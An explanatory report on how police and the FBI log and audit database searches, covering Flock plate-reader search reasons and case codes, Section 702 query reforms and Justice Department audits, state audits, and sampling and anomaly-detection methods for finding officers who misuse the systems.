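People outside the police can seldom check a typed reason. When RANGE Media reviewed searches on the Flock network, it could not work out what an Oklahoma Bureau of Narcotics officer was trying to do with a search logged as "METH." A case code is more useful because it points to a file, as it did for EFF in Johnson County.

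In July 2025, Flock gave agencies the option to require case codes, and it will require them for all police searches by the end of 2026. Officers may skip the code in an emergency, but the software will flag each of these searches for an administrator to review.

A missing case number is easy to find. The Institute for Justice cites an Alexandria Times report on at least 56 apparent misuses of the plate-reader database in Alexandria, Virginia. Most were entries without a case number or an adequate explanation. Those entries broke department policy, but an officer with a genuine case can forget to enter its number.

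A false code is harder to detect. In November 2025, a detective in the sheriff's office of Tooele County, Utah, searched the plate-reader system for a car belonging to the estranged husband of a woman the detective was seeing. He entered the number of a closed case, which the system accepted, and viewed 20 records of the car's locations. KSL, a Salt Lake City broadcaster, found the incident in internal affairs records. Investigators concluded that he had no legitimate reason to run the plate, and the state's police standards council suspended his certification for 18 months.

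Software could have caught this. A plate-reader system connected to an agency's case files could reject the numbers of closed or nonexistent cases and flag searches for plates that don't appear in the file. But detectives sometimes have good reason to return to a closed case, and they often search for a car because it is new to the investigation. Strict rules would therefore block honest work, but under loose ones an officer could justify an improper search with the number of any open case, especially a large one involving many vehicles.

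Some emergency bypass is necessary because patrol officers may need to find a car before anyone has opened a case. But if officers use it every day, administrators will have a long list of flagged searches, most of them legitimate. An officer who wants to avoid attention would do better to enter a real case number, since a search with a valid code doesn't receive this flag. The Johnson County searches had a valid code and would have met the new requirement.

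### Which misuse a stated reason exposes

One explanation for these results is that the reason field reveals searches that officers consider acceptable, such as those about immigration or protests, but misses private misuse, because a stalker enters a plausible reason. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Officers who typed "immigration," "no kings" or "RV" (residency verification) apparently saw nothing to hide, and some of their agencies defended the searches when EFF asked about them.

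Officers who tracked people for private reasons seldom said so in the reason field. The Tooele County detective used a case number to disguise the searches. A Tech Times UK headline about an officer in Florida describes 717 searches for an ex-wife "under fake felony charges." An officer in Milwaukee allegedly tracked a romantic partner and one of the partner's exes nearly 180 times in two months. According to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*, this came out only after the victims looked up their own plates on Have I Been Flocked? In Pinellas County, Florida, reporters noticed unusual patterns in a sheriff's audit data, and police arrested a deputy accused of searching 300 times for a woman he wanted to date.

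The joke entries are harder to reconcile with the explanation. An officer who types "LMAO" or "sexy" isn't trying to sound plausible, and seems to assume that nobody will read the entry. A stalker who assumes the same doesn't need a cover story. WDRB reports that agencies credited internal audits in most of the more than 70 misuse cases it reviewed, and an odd or missing reason may have prompted some of those audits. The known cases are also a biased sample, because an officer who searches for an ex twice a year under a real case number is unlikely to appear among them. They probably leave out the most convincing false reasons.

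Officers are candid about a search when they don't expect trouble from the people who will read the entry, whether or not the search is proper. Many typed "immigration" when they expected only colleagues to see it, but after reporters obtained the logs, surveillance centers advised officers to be vague.

Some entries fit both routine police work and harassment. Bob Sklar, a persistent critic of the local government in North Manchester, Indiana, used Have I Been Flocked? to find 63 searches for his car between December 2024 and the end of 2025. Officers from the town's police and the county sheriff's office had given reasons such as "Locate," "PATROL" and his last name. Both agencies told reporters that the searches were legitimate, and the sheriff's office said it had run its searches to keep officers safe during traffic stops. Nobody has charged Sklar with a crime. The reasons are too short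 for him or a reporter to tell whether any officers were keeping track of a critic rather than preparing for a traffic stop.

### Britain drops the duty to give a reason

The British government used part of this explanation to argue for ending the duty to record a justification, and it ended the duty through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Ministers argued that a computer can record the user, date and time automatically, but an officer has to enter the justification by hand. They also said the justification was of little use in investigating misuse, because a person who opens a record improperly is unlikely to give an honest reason. The government estimated that the change would save 1.5 million hours of police time a year, or about 12 minutes a week for each of the roughly 147,000 officers in England and Wales.

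Opponents, including the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, argued that the public needed more transparency about police access to records, not less. They could point to the Metropolitan Police, which had investigated more than 100 staff over possible improper access to information about Sarah Everard, a woman murdered by a serving officer in 2021. But that example partly supports the government, because few staff worked on the Everard case. An investigator could start with the names of those who had opened the files and ask each of them why.

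Dishonest officers will probably lie in the reason field, as the government argues, but a lie can still help an investigator. In Tooele County, the detective's closed case number gave internal affairs a specific claim to check and made it harder for him to say that he had searched by mistake. The government's argument also overlooks searches that an officer considers proper but a court or the public might not. A log with only a name, a plate and a time would not have shown that the Johnson County search was related to an abortion.

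Saving time is a benefit, but the police could have saved much of that time while still recording the reason. A system could fill in the incident number automatically when an officer assigned to a call runs a search, and ask for a typed reason only when there is no such number. The act removed only the legal duty to record a reason, so British forces can still do this. If they don't, their logs will contain less than the EU's Law Enforcement Directive still requires.

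The FBI took the opposite course with US person queries. Its staff could once pick from a set of prepared justifications, but the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court doubted that these were adequate, and since late 2021 staff have had to write a reason specific to the case. This takes longer than using a menu, but it gives the Justice Department lawyers who review the queries a factual claim to compare with the case file.

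## Inspectors who can read every entry

Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division make that comparison. In April 2024 Congress required the department to audit, within 180 days, every search that the FBI labels a US person query. The review rate, often the weakest part of a police department's oversight, rose to nearly 100% for those searches. The requirement followed years in which FBI staff ran tens of thousands of improper searches, and it lasted only two years.

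### The query standard

Every FBI search of Section 702 data must pass a three-part test called the query standard. The person searching must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search is reasonably likely to find some, and choose terms that avoid pulling up unrelated material. If an agent learns that a suspected foreign spy has been emailing an engineer in Ohio, the agent could search for the engineer's email address without suspecting the engineer of anything. Searching for everyone in the engineer's office would fail the test unless facts connected each of them to the spy. A search for a mistyped address also fails, because the agent has no facts about whoever uses it.

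Many FBI staff misunderstood the standard. According to the Justice Department Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), improper searches began to rise around 2016. Staff would search for a whole group of people for one reason, such as checking them for derogatory information, and a batch tool let them run many terms at once. In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court found that the FBI's procedures, as staff applied them, were inconsistent with the statute and with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The court also objected that FBI staff, unlike staff at the CIA and NSA, didn't have to explain their US person queries in writing.

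The FBI and Congress then changed the rules in stages:

| Date | Change | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Staff record a justification before viewing the results of a US person query | Auditors could not tell why staff had searched |
| June 2021 | A lawyer approves batches of 100 or more searches | One bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches |
| Summer 2021 | Staff must opt in to searching Section 702 data | Staff searched it by accident |
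| Fall 2021 | Staff type a specific reason instead of choosing one from a menu | The court doubted that menu choices explained anything |
| March 2022 | The Deputy Director approves searches about politicians and journalists | Staff had searched for a member of Congress |
| June 2023 | Penalties increase with repeated negligence | Congress asked what happened to staff who broke the rules |
| September 2023 | Staff type the reason before the search runs, and a lawyer approves every batch | Some staff had opened results without giving a reason |
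| April 2024 | A supervisor or lawyer approves every US person query, and the Justice Department audits each one | Congress wanted stronger controls without requiring a warrant |

After the 2019 change, the department was still finding improper searches in 2020 and 2021, including batches covering people arrested during the protests of summer 2020 and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Much of the *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024) turned existing FBI policy into statute. Its main additions were the approval of each US person query and the audit. The FBI has allowed only lawyers to give this approval, and staff can skip it if the search could help prevent death or serious injury.

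### What the auditors see

Each week the FBI sends the National Security Division logs of its searches. The division's lawyers can read every entry but can't look for searches that the logs omit, because they have no access of their own to the FBI's systems. They ask staff about doubtful searches and must report violations to the court.

The FBI's own Office of Internal Auditing checks the same searches. Its auditors compare the search term a lawyer approved with the one the agent typed, check that the approver had the authority to approve it, and look for limits the agent forgot to apply, such as a restriction to one type of case. They also assess whether the stated reason meets the query standard. A police supervisor can check far less when a Flock entry gives "inv" as the reason.

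The Inspector General's staff reviewed documents, interviewed 26 people and studied the first year under the new law, from April 20, 2024, to April 20, 2025. They relied on the division's decisions about individual searches rather than judging the searches themselves. The division had reviewed about 9,089 US person queries and found that 127, or 1.4%, broke the rules. The query total is higher than the FBI's published yearly counts because it includes repeated searches for the same term.

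| What went wrong | Searches |
|---|---|
| Typing error in the search term | 37 |
| Search broader than it should have been, usually because the user forgot an approved limit | 13 |
| Too few facts to justify the search | 18 |
| No lawyer's approval | 49 |
| Inadequate written reason | 3 |
| Search related to the media without the Deputy Director's approval | 7 |
| **Total** | **127** |

Only the 68 searches in the first three rows failed the query standard itself. The 18 searches without enough facts to justify them are the most worrying, but they make up just 0.2% of the total. If the reviewers judged the searches correctly, the FBI had largely stopped the kind of mass searching that the court condemned in 2018.

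That figure covers only searches that staff labeled as US person queries. The division also checked 10,667 searches that staff in 18 field offices and one headquarters division had labeled as not involving a US person. It found 64 mislabeled US person queries, and users had not obtained approval for 57 of them. One employee working from outdated guidance accounted for 37 of the mislabeled searches found across the division's reviews.

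Hardly anyone outside government can check the reviewers' work. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, gives a more recent compliance rate of 98.9%, but that figure also comes from the division's reviews. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, sued for FBI audit records and received heavily redacted pages. It says some of them show continuing negligence. Senator Ron Wyden (2026), who has read the surveillance court's secret March ruling, told colleagues that it describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights.

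Punishment has been rare. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI decided more than 800 cases under its new penalty rules and found negligence in six. One of the six had labeled an American as a foreigner to see the results without typing a reason. The FBI referred one other person for investigation of possible deliberate or reckless misconduct in searches about members of the media. These numbers are consistent with the finding that most errors were typos and oversights, though the FBI was judging its own staff.

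### Which reform deserves the credit

Congress asked the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General to identify the reforms behind any improvement, and the office credited several. It found that the opt-in had a "major impact" because it stopped most accidental searches. The approval rule for batch searches also seems to have worked. Reviewers had found only two batch searches that failed the query standard since September 2023, when the rule began to cover every batch. The office said that making staff type their reasons for searches had probably helped too, because it made them think about the standard and gave auditors something to check.

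The share of reviewed searches that failed the standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and then to less than 1% in the year after the new law. The FBI's internal auditors found a similar trend, with 82% of searches meeting the standard in their first sample, which ended in March 2021, and 96% in their second, which began that July. But by then the FBI had introduced, or was about to introduce, the opt-in, lawyer approval for large batches and new training, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

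The order of reforms can determine which one gets most of the credit for reducing improper searches. Suppose 94 of 1,000 searches are improper, and 70 of those are accidents. An opt-in that prevents the accidents leaves 24 improper searches among 930, or about 2.6%, even if nobody understands the rules any better. A prompt to type a reason, had it come first, might have stopped many of the same accidents by alerting users that they were searching intercepted messages.

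The 2024 law made the problem worse by changing so much at once. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* counts 56 changes. The FBI could have learned more by starting each reform in a few field offices and comparing them with the rest, but it would have had trouble justifying leaving known abuses unchecked elsewhere during the trial. The Inspector General's staff did not try to measure any single reform's effect and warned that one good year was not enough to show that the improvement would last.

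### Audit fatigue

For much of the review, the internal audit unit responsible for these searches had three full-time employees and three contract auditors, with more than a dozen positions vacant. Its leaders had already sent candidates for background checks when the new administration froze hiring in January 2025. In March staff learned that their office would become part of another division and lose its assistant director, who resigned the next month. The contract for the outside auditors was due to end in 2026.

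This small unit was reviewing the same US person queries as the Justice Department. The Justice Department OIG recommended that the department's lawyers continue to check all of them while the FBI's auditors took samples or looked at other problems. That seems sensible, because the lawyers work outside the FBI and already report violations to the court. It would also reduce how often an agent has to explain the same search.

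Some witnesses feared the scrutiny had gone too far. They described "audit fatigue," in which agents skip a search because the paperwork and later questions are too much trouble, or because they fear punishment for an honest mistake. Several had heard colleagues call the penalties "FISA jail." If agents skip searches they need, they may miss warnings of an attack. The audit office was preparing a Query Assistant, a tool that rates the risk that a planned search breaks the rules. Some witnesses worried that agents would abandon a proper search after seeing a high rating.

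The evidence for this fear is weak. None of the interviewees who ran searches said they were reluctant themselves; they repeated what they had heard from others. Since June 2023, staff at one mid-sized field office have had to write a reason and get a lawyer's approval for every Section 702 search, including searches about foreigners. Witnesses there said that lawyers could handle the work and that agents liked having a record to protect them.

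The fall in the number of searches could mean that agents gave up needless searches, useful ones or both. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that the staff of PCLOB, the federal privacy and civil liberties board, credited the reforms with deterring unnecessary searches but also worried that agents had become reluctant to run proper ones. The published count then rose by about a third in 2025 while the audits continued, which is hard to explain if fatigue was steadily getting worse. A better test would be to check closed investigations for searches that agents should have run but didn't. The Inspector General's staff found that neither the FBI nor the Justice Department had analyzed why searches had declined.

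### The audit requirement expires

The 2024 law ended the audit requirement on April 20, 2026, or earlier if the attorney general certified that the FBI had its own process for auditing every US person query. Section 702 was due to expire at about the same time, but Congress extended it to April 30 through *H. R. 8322* (2026) and then to June 12 through *S. 4465* (2026). Neither law mentioned the audits, so the audit requirement had ended by April 20. A later House bill, printed in the Congressional Record, would have extended Section 702 to July 2, but it did not become law.

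The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the old law still governs surveillance under court orders that were in force when Section 702 lapsed. FBI staff should therefore still need approval and a written reason for each US person query, because the law required the court-approved procedures to include those rules. Congress had put the audit requirement in a separate provision, so the Justice Department now seems to be reviewing every query by choice, unless the court's secret March order requires it.

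An April 2026 proposal in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require the FBI to send the written reasons for its US person queries each month to a civil liberties officer who works for the Director of National Intelligence. The officer would be an additional reviewer outside the FBI and the Justice Department, but still inside the executive branch.

The proposal hasn't become law. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrats on the intelligence committees, want to renew Section 702 before the new Congress arrives. Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms. Supporters hope to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, over the objections of more than 25 civil society groups. As of November 18, it was undecided whether the bill would include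 it, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

### State auditors and police databases

No comparable team reads every search in most police databases. State auditors have occasionally examined them from outside, with very different methods.

In February 2013 Minnesota's Legislative Auditor reported on police use of driver's license records. In an earlier case of serious abuse, more than 100 officers had looked up one former policewoman, Anne Rasmusson, over 400 times in all. The auditor's staff analyzed a year of searches for suspicious patterns, such as officers looking up people who shared their last name or searching mostly for people of one sex. They concluded that more than half of the roughly 11,000 law enforcement users of the state's driver's license website might have made questionable searches.

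That finding suggests widespread misuse, but it doesn't show how often misuse occurred. An officer with a common last name will sometimes stop a stranger who shares it, and an officer who investigates domestic violence may search for more women than men. The auditors could find these patterns across the whole state, but someone would have to check the underlying cases to tell which searches were improper.

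In 2020, the California State Auditor examined plate-reader programs at four agencies, the Fresno and Los Angeles police and the Marin and Sacramento county sheriffs, and surveyed 391 police and sheriff's departments across the state. Los Angeles alone had more than 320 million plate images, and 99.9% of them had not matched any list of wanted vehicles when the cameras took them. The auditor found that the four agencies had failed to audit their officers' searches adequately, although SB 34 required their policies to include a process for periodic audits. As a result, the agencies' managers would not have known whether misuse was common or rare.

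In Illinois, the audit mainly examined who had access. The state forbids police to share plate data for immigration enforcement or for investigations of people who seek abortions that are legal in Illinois. In 2025, after news of the Johnson County search, Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias's office reviewed data sharing by 12 local police agencies that used Flock. It announced in August that Flock had violated state law by giving US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data through a pilot program. Flock then paused its federal pilot programs. Earlier, the office had found 262 immigration-related searches of Mount Prospect's cameras between mid-January and April.

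The Illinois audit brought the quickest change because the office could object to a whole category of access without proving any one officer's intent. But it could count only the immigration searches that officers had recorded as such. The Minnesota method could have caught officers who lied about their reasons or gave none, but it also flags many innocent ones. State auditors would do best to use both methods and then check some of the case files, as the FBI's reviewers do.

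### Whether an audit can replace a warrant

Opponents of warrantless searches say that even a perfect audit comes too late and is done by the wrong people. Just Security argues that the Fourth Amendment requires a neutral judge, and that the executive branch can't replace one by checking its own work. The FBI's past searches for protesters, journalists and campaign donors support this concern. *The 702 Ultimatum* (Guariglia, 2026) sets out EFF's position that Congress should let Section 702 lapse rather than renew it without a warrant requirement.

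A judge would also create a record of refused requests, which the FBI doesn't keep. Paul Abbate, the deputy director until January 2025, told the Inspector General's staff that he had refused several sensitive searches, but without records they could not examine those refusals. According to a Senate speech in the Congressional Record, the FBI ran more than three times as many sensitive searches in 2025 as in 2024. Without a record of refusals, nobody can tell whether agents made more requests or the FBI's leaders approved a larger share of them.

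Defenders of the current system reply that the government already has the messages lawfully. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares searching them to an FBI agent using tax returns held by the Internal Revenue Service in a tax fraud case. It also notes that the surveillance court has held four times that an FBI query is not a separate search under the Fourth Amendment. One weakness of the tax comparison is that taxpayers knowingly send their returns to the government, while an American who emails a friend abroad is not knowingly sending the government anything. The FBI also generally needs a judge's order to get a tax return from the IRS when it is investigating most crimes unrelated to tax.

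Other courts have been less accepting. In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York held in *Hasbajrami* that searching the stored messages raises a constitutional question separate from collecting them. In February 2025 the trial judge in that case became the first to conclude that such searches require a warrant, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The case was back before the appeals court in March 2026.

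The practical objection to requiring a warrant is that it could block useful searches about people who have done nothing wrong. In early 2021, most of the increase in the FBI's US person queries came from an investigation of foreign hackers trying to break into American infrastructure. An investigator might search for a company the hackers had targeted in order to warn it, but could hardly show probable cause that the company was a foreign agent. Just Security answers that the main proposals have exceptions for legitimate security needs, so whether a warrant requirement would block such searches depends largely on how broad those exceptions are.

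The government's argument that warrant applications would overwhelm the courts is weaker than it was when the FBI ran more than 200,000 searches a year. Most proposals would let agents check whether an American had been in contact with a target before they applied for a warrant. Only about 2,100 of the counted queries in 2025 returned any data, so there might be no more applications than that, although searches missing from the count could add to the number. Agents might also have less to fear, because a judge would refuse a weak application, instead of an auditor penalizing them months later for a poorly justified search.

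Representative Jim Himes defends the 2024 reforms as a way to protect Americans and improve the FBI's poor compliance record. The Inspector General's figures support him on compliance, but they measure how well staff follow the query standard, which allows searches for people nobody suspects. Even perfect compliance wouldn't address the objection that the standard is too low for reading an American's private messages, and on that question the case for requiring a judge's approval is stronger.

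A warrant requirement would still depend on the software and its users to recognize when a search takes place. FBI staff who clicked on names in the filter function would have had no more reason to seek approval from a judge than from a lawyer.

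## Finding misuse among millions of entries

The Justice Department's lawyers could read every US person query because the FBI made only about 9,000 of them in a year. Police departments can rarely do this. Norfolk's 230,000 plate-reader searches in two years come to about 315 a day. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need more than five hours every day, and a minute is too short to open a case file.

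Most departments therefore have to choose which entries to read. They can draw entries at random, use software to find odd patterns, or compare every search with their other records and read only the searches those records don't explain. To see how these methods differ, suppose a department's officers ran 20,000 searches last year, 20 of them improper. These numbers are invented, and no department knows how many of its searches were actually improper.

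### Random samples

If 20 of a log's 20,000 entries are improper searches, a reviewer who draws 100 entries at random has only about a 9.5% chance of drawing even one of them. The chance of missing any particular improper search is 99.5%, so the chance of missing all 20 is about 0.995^20, or 90.5%.

For a 95% chance, the sample size n has to satisfy (1 − n/20,000)^20 = 0.05, which gives about 2,800 entries. A sample that large would contain about three improper searches on average, and the reviewer would still have to recognize them.

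A clean result from a small sample is weak evidence. If 590 of the 20,000 searches were improper, a sample of 100 would miss all of them about one time in 20. A spot check of 100 entries that finds nothing rules out very widespread misuse, but less common misuse could go undetected.

Misuse is also hard to recognize because a single search for an ex-wife's car looks like any other search. For each entry in the sample, a reviewer should look up every other search for the same plate. This takes little time, and an officer who is stalking somebody has usually searched more than once.

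Random sampling has two advantages. Officers can't learn which searches to avoid, because reviewers may check any entry. And if the reviewer can recognize misuse, the share of improper searches in the sample is an estimate of the share in the whole log. The other methods find more misuse for the same effort, but they don't provide this estimate.

### Unusual patterns

Software can check every entry for signs of misuse, such as repeated searches for one plate or searches by an officer who is off duty. These signs can be obvious. *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), a Washington Post investigation published by The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes a police chief in Braselton, Georgia, who looked up the plates of an ex-girlfriend and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times. He searched for the woman's car over about 13 months, often between midnight and 4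 a.m.

Suppose a detector catches 80% of improper searches and wrongly flags 1% of proper ones. In the example, it would flag 16 of the 20 improper searches and about 200 of the 19,980 proper ones. Only 16 of the 216 flags, or about 7%, would be correct. Proper searches outnumber improper ones by 999 to 1, so even a 1% error rate on them produces far more false flags than there are improper searches.

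This is still a big improvement on random sampling. A random sample of 216 entries would have about a one in five chance of including any improper search, while reviewing the 216 flagged entries turns up 16. The number of false flags is also manageable for many agencies. In EFF's dataset of 12 million searches, a 1% error rate would produce about 120,000 false flags in ten months, or about three a month for the average agency, though large departments would have many more.

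An agency can reduce the false flags by making the detector stricter, but it will miss more misuse. If a stricter version wrongly flagged only 0.1% of proper searches and caught half of the improper ones, it would produce about 30 flags, of which 10 would be right, and miss the other 10 improper searches.

The results also depend on how the software groups the entries. In Indianapolis, prosecutors charged an officer accused of using a colleague's login to track an ex-wife more than 1,000 times, according to the Institute for Justice. A detector that counts searches by user would flag the colleague. In Waukesha County, Wisconsin, several deputies together ran more than 100 searches for the car of a man who had filed a complaint against one of them. Counting searches by plate would reveal this pattern even if each deputy's count looked ordinary.

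Some of the most dangerous misuse follows no pattern, so a detector that looks for repetition would probably miss it. Police in Charlotte, North Carolina, arrested an officer accused of looking up an undercover investigator's vehicle for a drug suspect, and a single search like that could get someone killed.

### Explanations in other records

A third method looks in other records for the reason behind a search, since most proper searches leave traces there. In *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), Fabbri and LeFevre developed it for hospitals, whose systems record each time an employee opens a patient's file. The log alone doesn't show why Dr. Dave opened Alice's file, but if the appointments table lists an appointment between them, the software can offer that as an explanation.

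Fabbri and LeFevre call a general rule of this kind an "explanation template." The template in this example is "the patient had an appointment with the employee who opened the file." The software applies it in three steps:

1. It takes the patient and the employee from a log entry.
2. It looks in the hospital's other records for a link between them that fits a template.
3. It marks the entry as explained if it finds one, and leaves it for a reviewer if it doesn't.

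Software can find some of the templates that administrators would otherwise write themselves. Fabbri and LeFevre designed algorithms that search the database for links that account for many accesses, and tested them on a log and data from the University of Michigan Health System. According to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), a paper on monitoring health records, explanations of this kind accounted for over 94% of accesses.

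A police version would look for the searched plate in the officer's open cases, then look for a dispatch call the officer was handling at the time, and then check whether the officer was on shift. These checks don't depend on the reason field, so a false reason wouldn't help an officer much. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that an officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, admitted labeling searches for a girlfriend's car as "welfare" checks. A welfare check often begins with a call, and dispatch records would show whether there was one.

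In the running example, explaining 94% of entries would leave about 1,200 proper searches unexplained, along with the improper ones. The method works much better when combined with a pattern detector. The table assumes that nothing in the records explains any of the 20 improper searches and that the two methods' errors are independent.

| Method | Entries to read | Improper searches among them | Share improper |
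|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 2,800 | About 3 | 0.1% |
| Pattern detector | 216 | 16 | 7% |
| Unexplained entries | About 1,220 | 20 | 1.6% |
| Flagged and unexplained | About 28 | 16 | 57% |

These assumptions favor the combined method. A legitimate plate search made at 3 a.m. for an unusual case may be more likely both to trigger a flag and to lack a matching record, so the false flags would overlap more than assumed in the table. Some improper searches also have an explanation, such as when a detective is assigned to a case that involves an ex-partner.

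Police records may also explain a much smaller share of searches than hospital records do. A patient usually has an appointment before a doctor opens the file, but a patrol officer may search for a car that has just driven past. In Joplin, Missouri, the advocacy group DeFlock Joplin found that officers had linked less than 3% of searches to a criminal case. Matching by case code would leave the rest unexplained, so the software would have to rely on records of dispatch calls, traffic stops and shifts.

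Letting software find the templates is also risky, because a common link isn't necessarily a proper one. If officers often look up their own cars or their families' cars, an algorithm with access to vehicle registrations could learn "the car is registered at the officer's address" as an explanation. A person should approve each template before the software uses it to clear searches.

### What departments actually check

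Police in Evansville, Indiana, caught an officer misusing Clearview AI's facial recognition software because he ran far more searches than his casework would suggest. They noticed this in a March audit while preparing to renew the department's contract with the company, according to American City & County's *Evansville police to add safeguards after officer’s ‘misuse’ of AI software*. The officer had entered the case code of a real incident to disguise searches for people unconnected to it. Most of the photographs he submitted came from social media rather than security cameras, and the chief concluded that he was using the software for "social purposes."

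A check for missing or invalid case codes would not have caught these searches. The comparison with workload worked because it used information that the officer couldn't enter himself. But the audit began months after the improper searches, which ran from April to December 2023, even though the contract already required the department to monitor its use. The chief then ordered quarterly audits. The officer received a 21-day unpaid suspension and later resigned.

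Audit schedules and data retention periods vary among police agencies even within one state. In a November 2026 survey, KSL asked more than 30 Utah police agencies about their plate-reader safeguards, and 23 answered. West Jordan's police said they audit their system weekly. Some agencies kept plate data for seven days, others for up to nine months. Short retention protects drivers by leaving less data to search, but it could make an audit harder if the reviewer needs to see what a search returned and the images have been deleted.

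The duty to audit searches can be vague. The Utah State Tax Commission, which has its own law enforcement staff, requires members to keep a record of the number of plate searches, with crime types and incident numbers, for at least five years. But it says only that audits "should be conducted on a regular basis."

Utah lawmakers unveiled a draft bill on license plate readers in November, after KSL reported the Tooele County case. The bill would require audits four times a year and investigations of employees who might be misusing the system (Huntsman, 2026, *Draft Legislation For Use Of License Plate Readers*). Agencies would also have to publish their policies, according to KSL's *Utah lawmakers unveil draft legislation aimed at regulating police use*. Quarterly audits are better than none, but the method matters more. A department that read 25 random entries each quarter would read 100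 a year, which gives the 9.5% chance of success calculated above.

An agency that audits only its own staff also misses most searches of its cameras. Agencies in 45 states searched Weber County's 10 Flock cameras more than five million times, according to a report by the nonprofit Utah Civic Compact, cited by KSL. The police in Ogden, in the same county, have since closed their system to outside agencies, which now have to ask the department for data.

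In Norfolk, the problem is a lack of staff. The Institute for Justice (2026) says its lawsuit against the city showed that understaffed auditors cannot review searches effectively. The institute has an interest in saying so, because it wants courts to require warrants. But the "la la la la" entries support its claim, since nobody noticed them even though an auditor could have found them by sorting the reason field.

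### Flock's Audit Assistance

Flock began offering its own pattern detector, Audit Assistance, to all agencies in April 2026. The software monitors searches continuously and alerts administrators to patterns "outside an agency's typical usage," according to the company's release in Police Magazine's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance, Its Latest Trust & Compliance Tool* (2026). Flock described the older way of auditing as "manual, tedious, and reactive." The software looks for signs of misuse such as repeated searches for the same vehicle and searches by off-duty officers.

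If many officers at an agency look up friends and relatives, a detector that uses the agency's typical behavior as its standard may not flag those searches. A former officer in Niceville, Florida, whose department fired him over 192 inappropriate searches, told the Post that "pretty much everybody" there misused the system. He had reason to exaggerate, and the chief said an audit had found only one person out of compliance. But if the officer was right, a detector trained on that department's searches could miss much of the misuse.

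The alerts also go to the agency's own administrators, which doesn't help if the person misusing the system is in charge, like the chief in Braselton. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal affairs detective with misusing Flock after the department had assigned the detective to investigate another officer's misuse.

Subordinates do sometimes report a superior's searches. In Jerome County, Idaho, the chief deputy found that the sheriff had repeatedly searched for a vehicle that did not belong to the county. The sheriff said he was testing the system. According to East Idaho News' *Jerome County sheriff used Flock cameras to search for wife's vehicle*, the chief deputy reported him to the state attorney general in line with an Idaho law that requires audits twice a year. The law gave the deputy a way to report the finding outside the sheriff's office, which an in-app alert does not provide.

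In August 2026, the sheriff's office in Bibb County, Georgia, said it was reviewing three queries "flagged by Flock's internal auditing algorithm." Kovac (2026), in *Georgia sheriff’s deputies arrested, charged with stalking, misusing Flock*, reported that three deputies resigned and were soon in jail on charges that included stalking. The sheriff's office said each deputy had searched for someone they had a personal relationship with, and that the cases were separate. Flock also credits the software in Albany, Georgia, where the police fired five officers in July.

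The Bibb County case is the clearest evidence that the software can find misuse, but Kovac doesn't report whether it flagged the searches before anyone outside the department noticed them. The office made its statement about the flags only after word of the searches had spread on social media.

That month, Langley wrote that reviews prompted by Audit Assistance had been "associated with arrests of several law enforcement officers." More than a third of Flock's customers had adopted the feature by then, and the company said it would require all police customers to use it by the end of the year. It also announced it would automatically lock out users whose activity meets certain criteria.

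A lockout can stop an officer from tracking somebody while supervisors investigate, which an ordinary audit can't do. But it also makes false flags more harmful. In the running example, about 200 of the 216 flagged searches were proper, and suspending everyone who made them could interrupt urgent investigations. Flock will presumably use stricter criteria for lockouts than for alerts, and if so, less misuse will trigger them.

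### Whether the arrests show that the software works

Flock and its supporters treat the arrests as evidence that the safeguards work. David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in Flock, told the Post that because of the company, more than 40 officers had faced consequences that they "otherwise would not have." The ACLU (2026) replies that nobody knows how many officers misuse the system, so the software could be catching 95% of them or 5%. The group wants an independent evaluator to test the software.

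The ACLU is right about the arithmetic. The Braselton case also shows that a log can be useful as evidence of misuse without having alerted anyone to it. Investigators used the audit logs, and Langley cited this in a talk as a sign that Flock's safeguards were working. But the ex-girlfriend learned of the tracking from a text the chief sent her, and she used Have I Been Flocked? to find out how often he had searched.

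An evaluator could estimate the software's catch rate without knowing the total number of offenders. At agencies that had Audit Assistance switched on, the evaluator would find officers whose misuse came to light in another way, such as a victim's complaint, and count how many the software had already flagged. If it had flagged 12 of 20 such officers, its estimated catch rate would be 60%. If it had flagged 30 officers in all, the estimated total would be 30 ÷ 0.6, or 50 offenders.

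This estimate would probably be too favorable. Victims tend to find out about frequent, obsessive searching, which software also finds easily. Officers who search rarely would therefore be missing from both groups. To look for them, the evaluator could also check a random sample of unflagged entries against case files. Flock's customers have the records for both tests.

### How known misuse came to light

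By August 2026, the Post had counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing plate readers. In 26 of the cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officer had spied on a partner, an ex, an ex's new partner or a woman the officer wanted to meet. Flock's system was involved in 46 cases.

The Institute for Justice has a longer list, with 197 incidents in a September 2026 version. About 30 of the incidents are errors, such as a camera misreading a plate, and others involve agencies sharing data improperly, so the total isn't a count of officers who misused the system. The table shows several ways cases on the institute's lists came to light. Some of these cases are allegations that no court has decided.

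| How it came to light | Place | Searches | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Little Rock, Arkansas | 28 for an ex-girlfriend's plates in 10 days | The department fired the officer |
| Complaint by the victim | Revere, Massachusetts | For a former girlfriend | Temporary unpaid suspension |
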